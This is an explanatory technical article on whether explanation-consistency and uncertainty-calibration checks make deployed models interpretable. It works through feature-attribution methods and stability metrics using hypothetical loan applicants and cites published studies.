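# Explanation consistency and uncertainty availability as transparency checks on deployed models: what they do and do not establish

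## The two checks and the inference drawn from them

A transparency check is a test that scores some property of a machine-learning model's explanations or uncertainty outputs, and that people then cite as evidence that the model is transparent. Two such checks are common for deployed models, which are models already in use on real cases. The first tests explanation consistency, which is whether the explanations for a model's predictions stay the same when something that should not matter changes, such as a tiny detail of the input. The second tests whether the model gives its users uncertainty estimates and whether those estimates are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the cases the model rates as 70% likely turn out true.

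An auditor can compute both scores without knowing how the model reaches its outputs. Passing both checks does not prove that people can understand the model, but the field's vocabulary encourages that inference. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, criticizes researchers' inconsistent use of "interpretability", "transparency" and "explainability". This inconsistency makes it easy to mistake a score for one property for a score for another.

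### A loan model and four ways to explain it

In a hypothetical example, a lender uses a model that estimates each applicant's probability of default from their income, debt ratio (the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments) and years employed. Dana earns $30,000 a year, has a debt ratio of 45% and has worked for five years. The model estimates her probability of default at 40%. The lender refuses anyone above 25%, so it refuses Dana.

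The model gives no reason for the 40%. A feature attribution gives a limited one by assigning each input a number for how much it contributed to this one prediction. The method that computes these numbers is called an explainer. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution relative to a baseline input, and points out that people similarly assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For Dana, a sensible baseline is a typical applicant who earns $50,000, has a debt ratio of 20% and, like her, has worked for five years. The model gives that applicant 10%, which leaves a difference of 30 percentage points to divide among the inputs.

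Years employed gets none of them, because Dana and the typical applicant have worked equally long. For the other two inputs, the lender can run the model on mixtures of the two applicants:

| Income | Debt ratio | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| typical | typical | 10% |
| Dana's | typical | 20% |
| typical | Dana's | 24% |
| Dana's | Dana's | 40% |

If Dana's income goes in first, it adds 10 points and her debt ratio then adds 20. If her debt ratio goes in first, it adds 14 and her income then adds 16. The order matters because the inputs interact. In this model, a low income adds more points when debt is high. The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, averages each input's contribution over the possible orders. Income gets (10 + 16) / 2 = 13 points and the debt ratio gets (20 + 14) / 2 = 17, which add up to the 30.

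With more inputs the recipe is the same. For M inputs, the attribution to input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S take Dana's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one, and 1/3 for the set of two.

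SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), is the best-known explainer of this type. It starts from the model's mean prediction instead of a single typical applicant, and it averages over the values that an absent input could take. For a model that is a plain weighted sum of independent inputs, each input's contribution is its weight times its distance from the average. If each point of debt ratio always added 0.6 points to the default probability, and the average ratio were 20%, Dana's 45% would account for 0.6 × 25 = 15 points. For most other models, an exact answer takes a lot of computation, so SHAP software approximates it.

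Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties, one of which they named "consistency". This property compares two models, whereas explanation consistency compares the explanations given to two similar applicants. It requires that if an input contributes at least as much in the second model as in the first, regardless of the other inputs, its attribution must not be lower in the second model. A proof that SHAP has this property is therefore no evidence that SHAP would pass the first check.

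Three other explainers come up often:

- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with the nearest copies counting most. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation.
- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way. Its attributions also sum to the difference between the two outputs.
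- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, is for image networks. It uses the gradients that flow into the network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse heat map of the regions that raised the score for a given class.

These methods can disagree even on a function simple enough to check by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed Integrated Gradients, consider the function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs change from a baseline of 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley calculation attributes half to each input, because the output rises only when the last input is added, and each input is last in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the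 two answers "somewhat subjective".

### What uncertainty adds

An attribution concerns why the model gave Dana 40%. It leaves open how far anyone should rely on the 40%.

The predicted probability of default tells Dana whether she missed the lender's threshold by a little or a lot, which a refusal alone does not. But the same 40% can arise in two different situations. The training data may have contained thousands of applicants like Dana, four in ten of whom defaulted, in which case more records of the same kind would hardly change the figure. Or it may have contained only a handful, and other models that fit the records equally well would have put her anywhere from 15% to 65%. The standard names for the two, used in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020), are aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the thing predicted, and epistemic uncertainty,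 which comes from not knowing which model is right. Almost any classifier can express aleatoric uncertainty through its output probabilities. Fewer express epistemic uncertainty, which can be estimated by training several models and measuring how far their predictions differ. A loan officer might reasonably let the refusal stand in the first situation and send it for manual review in the second.

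This paper is the source of the claim that such estimates are themselves a kind of transparency. Bhatt and colleagues define algorithmic transparency as exposing information about a model's behaviour to the people it concerns, and they observed that machine-learning researchers had mostly treated explainability as a proxy for it. They thought this was incomplete, because someone can have the reasons for a prediction and still be unable to judge whether the model is wrong or has learned enough for the task. So they proposed uncertainty as a "complementary form of transparency", and argued that it can help developers find groups underrepresented in the training data, decision-makers judge when to rely on a prediction, and users form appropriate trust.

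Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a cancer-diagnosis system that refers a case to a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance of being wrong. An underconfident system wastes the doctor's time on cases it had right, while an overconfident one leads to patients receiving unnecessary treatment or missing treatment they need. They therefore insist on calibration, because uncalibrated estimates give people false information and a model that issues them "cannot be transparent". They add that someone must also communicate the estimates effectively. They concede that calibrated estimates can still be useless, as when a loan model gives every applicant the average default rate.

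Others have since built the idea into frameworks. *Engineering Trustworthy AI* (2024), a guide for developers, puts explanations and quantitative measures of prediction uncertainty under a single transparency requirement. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, counts a model's ability to communicate its own uncertainty as "epistemic transparency", one of four dimensions it lists.

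### Why people want the checks

Suppose Dana applies again a week later, after a $50 raise. The model's output moves from 40% to 39.9%, but the main reason for refusal changes from her debt ratio in the first letter to her income in the second. Nothing about her finances can explain the switch, and if she spent that week planning how to pay down her debts, she now doesn't know whether to continue.

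The first check is meant to catch this. The most relevant version here is stability, in which the tester holds the model and the explainer fixed and compares explanations across similar inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) made the original case for it in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, arguing that "similar inputs should give rise to similar explanations". *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) reports that very small changes to an input can drastically alter LIME and SHAP explanations, even when the underlying model is robust to those changes. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* that an explanation ought to change when the model's behaviour does, so the complaint about Dana's letters holds only if the model treated her two applications in the same way.

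In lending, the reasons also have legal weight. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, the US rule Regulation B requires a lender who rejects an application to give the principal reasons and accurately describe the features it considered, but not to state how or why a feature counted against the applicant. In Britain, *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the data-protection regulator (ICO), lists "meaningful information about the logic" among the things people may be entitled to when a decision is fully automated.

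The second check is justified because Dana should be able to learn how uncertain the model's estimate for her was. If the estimate was little better than a guess, she has grounds to ask for a human decision. A lender can offer her one on that basis only if it sees the uncertainty.

### The inference

None of this is in dispute here. A lender whose model fails either check may well have something to fix. The harder question is what follows when the model passes both, and to answer it one has to write the reasoning out:

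1. The model's explanations are consistent.
2. Consistent explanations describe the model's real reasons.
3. The model exposes calibrated uncertainty to its users.
4. Explanations that describe the model's real reasons, together with calibrated uncertainty, amount to understanding the model.

So the model is interpretable.

Interpretability here means the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs well enough to predict, check or correct them, though the term is also defined in other ways. Premise 2 is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model relies on.

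The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, but the checks test only premises 1 and 3. The stability check runs the explainer on neighbouring inputs and compares the results, while the calibration check compares the stated probabilities with the record of who defaulted. Neither compares an attribution with the workings of the model or tests whether a loan officer can predict what the model will do next.

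Premise 2 is hard to measure directly. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a true answer key for explanations would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could think of no experiment that separated errors in the explanation method from errors in the model or side effects of altering the data. Consistency can be measured without an answer key, which largely explains its appeal as a substitute.

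A stability score cannot settle a disagreement between explainers, as the function that returns the smaller of two inputs shows. When the first input rises from 1 to 1.01 and remains the smaller, Integrated Gradients attributes 1.01 to it and nothing to the second input, while the Shapley calculation attributes 0.505 to each. Both sets of attributions have barely changed, so both explainers are stable, but they still disagree about whether the second input mattered.

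Premise 2 could be read more modestly, as claiming that consistency makes faithfulness more likely but does not guarantee it. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a study of explanation tools on credit models, offers some support for this reading. The researchers tested whether changing the features that a tool had picked out lowered the predicted default risk more than changing randomly chosen features did. Some tools passed reliably, and others did no better than random choice. The tools that did well on such tests largely agreed with one another, while the poor ones were more likely to give inconsistent results. However, agreement between different tools is not the same as one tool's consistency across similar applicants. FinRegLab also warns that agreement is valuable only when the tools themselves are good, since a sound tool should not match one that picks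 features at random.

Premise 4 also has a gap. Suppose Dana's attributions are entirely faithful (13 points for income, 17 for debt ratio, none for years employed) and the 40% risk estimate is well calibrated. She still could not tell whether a debt ratio of 30% would have got her the loan. The model's risk estimate might climb steadily as the debt ratio rises from 20% to 45%, or it might jump when the ratio reaches 40%, and either pattern fits the same four rows of the table. Which pattern the model follows is probably the most useful thing for Dana to know about it, and she could not work that out even from a perfect score on both checks.

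Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call stability a key desideratum for interpretability, and Bhatt and colleagues call calibration a precursor to using uncertainty as transparency. Both claims are about what a good system needs. The inference goes further by treating the two properties as enough. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) do not make that inference in their US Food and Drug Administration framework for explainable features in AI devices. They score consistency across similar inputs and fidelity to the model's internal mechanisms as separate criteria, and they add another for whether the explanations affect how well people perform their task.

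## Explanation consistency: definitions and formulas

Stability is one of several properties that researchers call consistency. Dana's attributions depend on her application, the model, the explainer and, for many explainers, random numbers that the software draws. A tester can vary any one of these, hold the others fixed and measure how much the attributions change. Each choice gives a different test, and a system can pass one but fail another.

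| What changes | What stays fixed | Name of the property |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random seed | Input, model, explainer | Repeatability |
| The input, slightly | Model, explainer | Stability |
| The input, to another of the same class | Model, explainer | Same-class consistency |
| The model, to another of near-equal accuracy | Input, explainer | Retraining consistency |
| The explainer | Input, model | Agreement between explainers |
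| The date | Often nothing for certain | Consistency over time |

DFKI, the German research centre that publishes an online catalogue of explanation metrics, points out that repeatability only matters for explainers with a random component. LIME makes its altered copies at random, and SHAP software usually samples the combinations of inputs it tries. Integrated Gradients returns the same numbers every time if the baseline and number of steps are the same, so it passes automatically. LIME would also pass if the lender fixed the random seed, but this would only hide the sampling error, since a different seed would still give different numbers.

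Retraining consistency matters because lenders periodically replace their models, and two equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. Consistency over time is the hardest property to interpret. When a lender compares this month's attributions with last January's, the applicants have changed, and the model and software may have too, so any of these could cause a difference.

Researchers use "consistency" for several different properties. Dembinsky and colleagues use it when comparing explanations across repeated runs. They use "continuity" when comparing explanations of similar inputs, a property most other researchers call stability. Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" for a comparison between two models. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, use it for whether two inputs that get the same explanation also get the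 same prediction. A claim that a model's explanations are "95% consistent" therefore means very little unless the reader knows what the tester varied and which formula produced the number.

### Three explanations to compare

Suppose the lender refuses another applicant, Omar, whose estimated probability of default is also 40%. The explainer gives half the responsibility to his debt ratio and the rest to his income and years employed. To check stability, a tester puts all the inputs on a common scale and makes two slightly altered copies of his application, A and B, each at a distance of 0.1 from the original.

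| | Debt ratio | Income | Years employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Copy A | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Copy B | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

In both copies, some weight moves from the debt ratio to income, and in copy B enough moves to make income the top reason. How inconsistent the explanations appear depends on the formula.

### Measuring how far the attributions move

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability with the local Lipschitz ratio, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the worst case among nearby inputs:

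L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Between Omar and copy A, the attributions change by (0.05, −0.05, 0), which has length about 0.071. Dividing by 0.1 gives a ratio of 0.71. For copy B, the change is (0.12, −0.12, 0), with length about 0.170, and the ratio is 1.70. If these are the only two neighbours, Omar's score is the larger ratio, 1.70. An explainer scores well when no nearby input gets disproportionately different attributions.

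Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a local ratio because they see no reason to expect similar explanations for very different inputs. For each input, they search for the nearby input with the largest ratio, using up to 200 calls to the explainer, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. In one case, the search started from a photograph of a bull mastiff and found an altered copy that looks almost identical. The model's confidence fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the map of important pixels was very different.

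This kind of search makes little sense for categorical inputs, because nobody can change a category by a tiny amount. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola propose a weaker version that compares only real cases from the test set. They used it on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, with about 600 cases. The weaker score takes little computation, but it depends on who is in the test set, and if nobody there closely resembles Omar, there is no one to compare him with.

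Researchers disagree about what ratio is good. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal, and they use the ratio only to rank explainers against one another. Agarwal and colleagues, citing later work by Alvarez-Melis, write that the ratio should be close to 1. A target of 1 seems arbitrary, because the ratio changes with the units. If the tester writes Omar's attributions as percentages (50, 30 and 20), the ratios for the same two copies become 71 and 170.

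#### Max-sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions within a chosen radius r:

S(x, r) = max over x′ within r of x of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

Omar's score is 0.17, from copy B. Max-sensitivity cannot exceed the Lipschitz ratio times the radius, which here is 1.70 × 0.1 = 0.17.

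The reason for the change is that many neural networks compute functions made of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, and a gradient-based explanation can jump when the input crosses an edge. Suppose the attributions jump by 0.17 between two inputs on either side of an edge. If the inputs are 0.1 apart, the Lipschitz ratio is 1.7, and if they are 0.001 apart, it is 170. The ratio has no upper limit, and the score mostly reflects how close the search came to the edge. Max-sensitivity is 0.17 in both cases.

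The measure is also easy to estimate. The tester draws random neighbours and keeps the largest change, although this gives an underestimate if the sample misses the worst neighbour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explainers, treats the measure as standard.

On images of handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found a max-sensitivity of 0.86 for plain gradients and 0.77 for Integrated Gradients. They then applied SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of many noisy copies of the input, and the scores fell to 0.23 and 0.22. Lower is better, and an explainer that returned the same attributions for every input would score zero, the best possible result.

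#### Relative stability

Both measures depend on the overall size of the attributions, so they are unfair to an explainer that happens to use large numbers. Agarwal and colleagues use percentage changes instead. Their relative input stability is

RIS(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

with each division done feature by feature and a small minimum on the denominator to prevent division by zero. They count only neighbours for which the model predicts the same class. In copy B, the debt ratio's attribution falls by 24% and income's rises by 40%, which gives a length of √(0.24² + 0.40²) ≈ 0.47. The corresponding figure for copy A is 0.19. If the percentage changes in the inputs had a length of 0.1, the two copies would score 4.7 and 1.9. In spite of its name, a higher score means a less stable explanation.

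Two variants keep the numerator and replace the denominator. Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in the network's internal activations, and relative output stability divides by the change in the model's raw output. Both allow for explanations that change because the model's behaviour changed.

The loan model's raw output is the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. If the model gives Omar 40% and copy B 41%, the logit changes by only 0.04 and relative output stability is about 11. If it gives copy B 48% instead, the logit changes by 0.33 and the score is about 1.4. The attributions are the same in both cases, but the second score is about eight times lower, and therefore better, because the model's output changed more. An explainer scores well on this measure when its attributions change roughly in proportion to the model's output.

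However, percentages exaggerate changes in small attributions. If an unimportant feature's attribution goes from 0.001 to 0.003, the 200% change outweighs all the changes in copy B, even though no applicant would notice it. Dana's attribution for years employed was exactly zero, so the formula as written is undefined for her. Software needs a second safeguard in the numerator for cases like hers.

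Agarwal and colleagues tested the three measures on seven explanation methods, including a control that assigned importance at random. They took 100 test cases from each of three datasets, one of which contained the records of 1,000 clients of a German bank, and made 50 slightly perturbed copies of each case. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output measures, by 12.7% on average. With the neural network, every method's median instability was lower on relative input stability than on the other two measures, so figures from different measures cannot be compared.

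### Measuring direction and order

Other measures disregard how far the attributions move and compare their proportions or their order. Cosine similarity is the most common measure of proportion:

cos(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖)

The dot means multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding the results. The cosine is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions, even if one explainer's numbers are ten times larger. For Omar and copy A, it is 0.37 / (0.616 × 0.604) ≈ 0.99. For copy B, it is 0.356 / (0.616 × 0.601) ≈ 0.96.

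When all the attributions are positive, the cosine is high almost regardless of their values, so 0.96 is weaker evidence of consistency than it appears. Reversing Omar's explanation to (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) would still give a cosine of 0.76.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the features. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of features and dᵢ is the number of places by which feature i moved. Copy A has the same order as Omar, so its rank correlation with him is 1. In copy B, the debt ratio and income swap places, so each moves by one, and the result is 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.5. A complete reversal would give −1.

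Top-k overlap is simpler still. It is the share of the k most important features that two explanations have in common.

| Measure | Copy A | Copy B | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ratio | 0.71 | 1.70 | 0 |
| Distance between attributions | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Relative change in attributions | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
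| Top-1 overlap | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Top-2 overlap | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Whether copy B is a failure depends on what the lender tells the applicant. If the refusal letter gives only the main reason, Omar is told that his debts are too high and copy B that his income is too low, a difference that a cosine of 0.96 does not reflect. If the letter lists the top two reasons in no particular order, both applicants get the same letter. It is sensible to choose the measure according to what applicants receive, and a single "consistency score" reported without explaining that choice should not reassure anyone.

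Measures of order have the opposite weakness, because they exaggerate small changes between nearly tied features. Suppose an applicant has attributions of (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) and a copy has (0.32, 0.33, 0.35). The order has reversed, so the rank correlation is −1 and the top-1 overlap is zero. But no attribution has changed by more than 0.03, and the cosine is 0.997. At a distance of 0.1, the Lipschitz ratio would be 0.42, which is lower, and so better, than copy A's, even though copy A kept the features in the same order.

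According to DFKI, published stability metrics differ mainly in how they define a similar input. Some testers take everything within a fixed radius, and some take the nearest cases in the data. Others construct similar inputs from domain knowledge, or accept only inputs with the same predicted label. Two testers could apply the same formula to the same model and get different scores just because they define similar inputs differently.

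### Comparing inputs of the same class

A much looser idea of similarity is that two inputs belong to the same class. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, use it to build what they call the Explanation Stability Score. They compute SHAP attributions for a set of texts, pair up the texts that share a label, and average the cosine similarity over all N pairs:

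ESS = (1/N) Σ cos(φ(x₁), φ(x₂))

They tested three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT, which they had trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The reviews came from two standard datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. They also paraphrased the texts by replacing words with synonyms, with a 20% chance of replacement, and computed the score again. On the test data, the scores were as follows:

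| Model | SST-2 | SST-2, paraphrased | IMDB | IMDB, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.149 | 0.134 |
| RoBERTa | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.189 | 0.170 |
| DistilBERT | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Sakib and colleagues suggest reading a score near 1 as consistent and a score near 0 as inconsistent. By that standard all three models are inconsistent, since the highest score was 0.22, for RoBERTa on the IMDB training data. Sakib and colleagues nevertheless describe BERT as a good balance of consistency and fidelity.

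We should expect a low score from this formula, though, because two negative reviews may have nothing in common except their verdict. The same is true of refused loans. Dana's points fell entirely on income and debt ratio. A second refused applicant, Lena, might have a typical income and debt ratio but have only just started working, so that all 30 of her points fall on years employed. The cosine between the two explanations is 0, yet both may be correct, because the lender refused Dana and Lena for different reasons. A model that refused everyone for the same reason would score well on same-class consistency, but that is not obviously desirable.

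Text explanations are also harder to compare, because SHAP gives each token (a word or part of a word) its own attribution and two reviews contain different tokens. The paper gives no rule for matching tokens across reviews. If the vectors are matched by position, the fifth token of one review is compared with the fifth token of the other, and the score partly measures where the emotional words fall in the sentence.

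The paraphrase test avoids some of this because it measures whether the score drops when the wording changes slightly. BERT's score on SST-2 fell from 0.110 to 0.095, which is statistically significant (p = 0.021). However, the test still compares two averages over same-class pairs. Comparing each review with its own paraphrase would have tested stability more directly. Sakib and colleagues also conclude that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust to paraphrasing. Its scores fell less in absolute terms, but they were already very low. Proportionally, they fell by 13% to 23%, compared with 9% to 14% for the two larger models.

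Sakib and colleagues' second metric, fidelity, gives reason for caution about the first, consistency. It masks the five tokens with the largest SHAP values and records how much the model's confidence drops, on the assumption that important tokens should affect confidence. RoBERTa had the highest consistency in every comparison and also the lowest fidelity. Masking its top five tokens lowered its confidence by only about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.2 to 2.5 for BERT. Sakib and colleagues suspect a numerical problem. They also describe fidelity in one place as a correlation, so it is unclear exactly what these figures measure.

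They acknowledge that the score "inherits explainer noise". An exact SHAP calculation for a text of n tokens needs 2ⁿ runs of the model, and they allowed 100 runs per text. This gives a very rough estimate for a long review, so some of the variation between explanations probably comes from the sampling.

### Comparing repeated runs

Repeatability measures how much explanations of the same input vary between runs. The simplest approach, which DFKI describes, is to explain the input several times and count how often the explanation is identical. Other researchers calculate the variance of each feature's attribution across the runs.

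Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask a more practical question, which is how far down a ranking one can trust the order. They run the explainer many times on one input and treat each feature's attributions as a distribution. For two features with distributions p and q, they then compute

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The fraction is the area under both distribution curves divided by the area under at least one. The distance d is 0 when the curves coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. An explanation is "k-stable" if k is the largest number of top features for which every pair of them is at least a threshold distance apart. Conti and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9.

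They work out what this means when both distributions are bell curves with the same standard deviation σ. If the averages are Δ apart, then

d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ / 2σ

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For d to reach 0.9, the two averages must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Suppose Omar's attributions of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 are averages over many runs of LIME, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The debt ratio and income are four standard deviations apart, so d is 0.98. Income and years employed are only two apart, so d is 0.81, which is below the threshold. Omar's explanation is therefore 2-stable.

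The debt ratio reliably ranks above income, but income's place in the top two is less secure. If the attributions vary independently, years employed will outrank income in about 8% of runs. Conti and colleagues offer a second version that checks whether every feature inside a group is separate from every feature outside it. For LIME on a dataset about customers leaving a company, they could separate the top six features from the rest in about 60% of cases, but the top four in only about 30%.

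Their main experiment used four tabular datasets, with 50 cases from each and 50 runs per case. SHAP did better than LIME. With a random-forest model, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's in every case from the customer and diabetes datasets, and in 74% of cases from a heart-disease dataset. DiCE, which bases its explanations on small input changes that would reverse the prediction, did poorly. On data about mobile phones, a control that assigned importance at random had a k at least as high as DiCE's in 82% of cases.

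SHAP's attributions on the customer and diabetes data were practically identical in every run, which Conti and colleagues attribute to the large number of samples. They acknowledge that enough sampling will make an explainer's output almost deterministic. They gave LIME and SHAP the same number of samples, so the comparison between those two is reasonable. But a vendor who reports high repeatability may simply have used more computing time to draw more samples.

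Conti and colleagues also derive a case where two features have the same average attribution but are far apart by this formula because one varies much more than the other between runs. When one standard deviation is twelve times the other, d is just over 0.9 and passes the threshold, even though neither feature reliably outranks the other. Conti and colleagues add that a completely unfaithful explainer can still reach the maximum score.

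### From the explanation back to the prediction

Dasgupta and colleagues turn the comparison around. The stability measures start from similar inputs and ask whether the explanations match. Their consistency starts from matching explanations and asks whether the predictions match. For an input x with explanation e(x), it is

m(x) = probability that f(x′) = f(x), for a random x′ with e(x′) = e(x)

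where f is the model's predicted class. In their example, a model looks at a photograph of a landscape, predicts savannah, and gets the explanation "contains a zebra". If other photographs with the same explanation lead to a prediction of rainforest, the explanation cannot be the full reason for the prediction.

Suppose ten applicants all receive the explanation "mainly debt ratio", and the lender refuses eight of them and approves two. The score is 0.8 for each refused applicant and 0.2 for each approved one, so the average is (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.68. Someone who saw only the explanation and guessed "refused" at random 80% of the time would be right 68% of the time. Someone who always guessed "refused" would be right 80% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues show that always guessing the more common decision gives an error rate between half the random guesser's rate and the full rate.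 Here the two error rates are 20% and 32%.

This makes their measure quite close to a test of whether an explanation is informative. Dasgupta and colleagues present it as one half of faithfulness. The other half, sufficiency, requires that if the explanation for one input also applies to a second, the second must get the same prediction, even if its own explanation is different. For example, if the explanation for a savannah prediction mentions only a baobab tree, a photograph with both a zebra and a baobab tree should also be classified as savannah. They set sufficiency aside for feature attributions because it is unclear when Omar's three numbers would "apply" to somebody else.

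They prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent in their sense. SHAP attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a fixed average, so two inputs with identical attributions must have the same output. LIME and plain gradients have no such guarantee. For example, if a loan model is a weighted sum, its gradient is the same for every applicant, so approved and refused applicants would all get the same explanation. That explanation would be perfectly stable, but nobody could tell from it whether an applicant was approved.

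A perfect consistency score can also be uninformative. Attributions are usually long decimals, so two applicants will almost never have exactly the same ones. If every explanation is unique, each applicant is compared only with himself and the score is automatically 1. Relatedly, Dasgupta and colleagues prove that nobody can verify the faithfulness of a black-box explainer unless its explanations compress the inputs, so that many inputs share the same explanation.

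### What the toolkits compute

Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, handles this by first sorting the attributions into a limited number of categories, using a rule the user can choose. If the rule keeps only the order and signs of the features, Dana, with 13 points for income and 17 for debt ratio, falls into the same category as an applicant with 5 and 7. Starting from the typical applicant's 10%, Dana reaches 40% and the lender refuses her, while the other applicant reaches 22% and gets the loan. SHAP's consistency is therefore perfect for the exact numbers but not after the software has sorted them into categories.

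The Quantus documentation also lists "lower" as the better direction for this metric, but it defines the metric as a probability that predictions agree, so higher is better. An auditor who followed that label would rank explainers in reverse order.

Quantus includes Dasgupta and colleagues' measure, the local Lipschitz ratio, max-sensitivity and all three relative stability measures. OpenXAI, a benchmark from several of the researchers who developed relative stability, also includes those three. It uses rank correlation and forms of top-k overlap to test faithfulness rather than consistency, by comparing an explanation with the known coefficients of a simple model. The two measures from 2026 are newer than either toolkit. Sakib and colleagues have published code for theirs, and Conti and colleagues plan to release their experimental code once their paper is accepted.

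## What a low consistency score can mean

Suppose the lender's tester reports a poor stability score because copy B of Omar's application got a different main reason from the original. The score does not show why the reasons differ, and each possible cause needs a separate check. The explainer may have drawn different random samples, or the model may have treated the copy differently. If the tester compared two versions of the model instead of two applications, another possible cause is that the training data does not determine which feature matters more.

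| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Random sampling in the explainer | Explain the same input many times |
| A changed prediction | Compare the model's outputs for the two inputs |
| A test that exaggerates small changes | Try other perturbations, distances and values of k, and include a random explainer as a control |
| A model that works differently nearby | Replace one feature at a time in both inputs and compare the outputs |
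| Data that do not settle which feature matters | Retrain the model several times and compare the explanations |

### Noise from the explainer

LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model by sampling, can give different attributions each time they explain the same prediction. The differences can be large. In a test reported in *S-LIME* (2021), LIME explained one prediction of a 500-tree random forest 100 times and selected only three features consistently. LIME's penalty on long explanations also raises the chance of picking irrelevant features.

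Repeated runs on Omar's own application show how much of the change is noise. Suppose, as before, that each LIME attribution has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. The difference between two runs on the same application then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.07. The debt ratio's attribution fell by 0.05 in copy A, well within that range. In copy B it fell by 0.12, and noise alone would produce a change that large about 9% of the time. If the tester averages 16 runs for each application, the standard deviation of the difference drops to 0.018. Noise alone would then rarely produce changes as large as 0.05 or 0.12.

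Measures that report the worst case are especially sensitive to noise. Suppose the tester knows Omar's attributions exactly but runs LIME only once on each of 50 neighbours. Even if all 50 have the same true attributions as Omar, the largest change in the debt ratio's attribution will typically be about 0.12, the same as copy B's. Testing more neighbours makes the score worse.

More sampling reduces this noise. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that KernelSHAP's error on a census income prediction was mostly variance rather than bias, so the estimates scatter around the right answer. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the scatter takes four times as many. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that KernelSHAP is exact when the features' contributions simply add up and the sample contains enough different combinations of features to determine them. Noise in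 KernelSHAP is therefore partly a sign that the features interact. For LIME, *S-LIME* notes that it is hard to tell in advance how many samples are enough, and proposes a method that adds samples until the selection of features is stable.

### A prediction that changed

If a small change to the input turns a refusal into an approval, the explanation should change too. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) presents a benchmark that excludes such cases. It runs the model on an image and an altered copy, and compares the explanations only if the model's top class is the same for both. It also reports the retention rate, the share of pairs that pass this filter.

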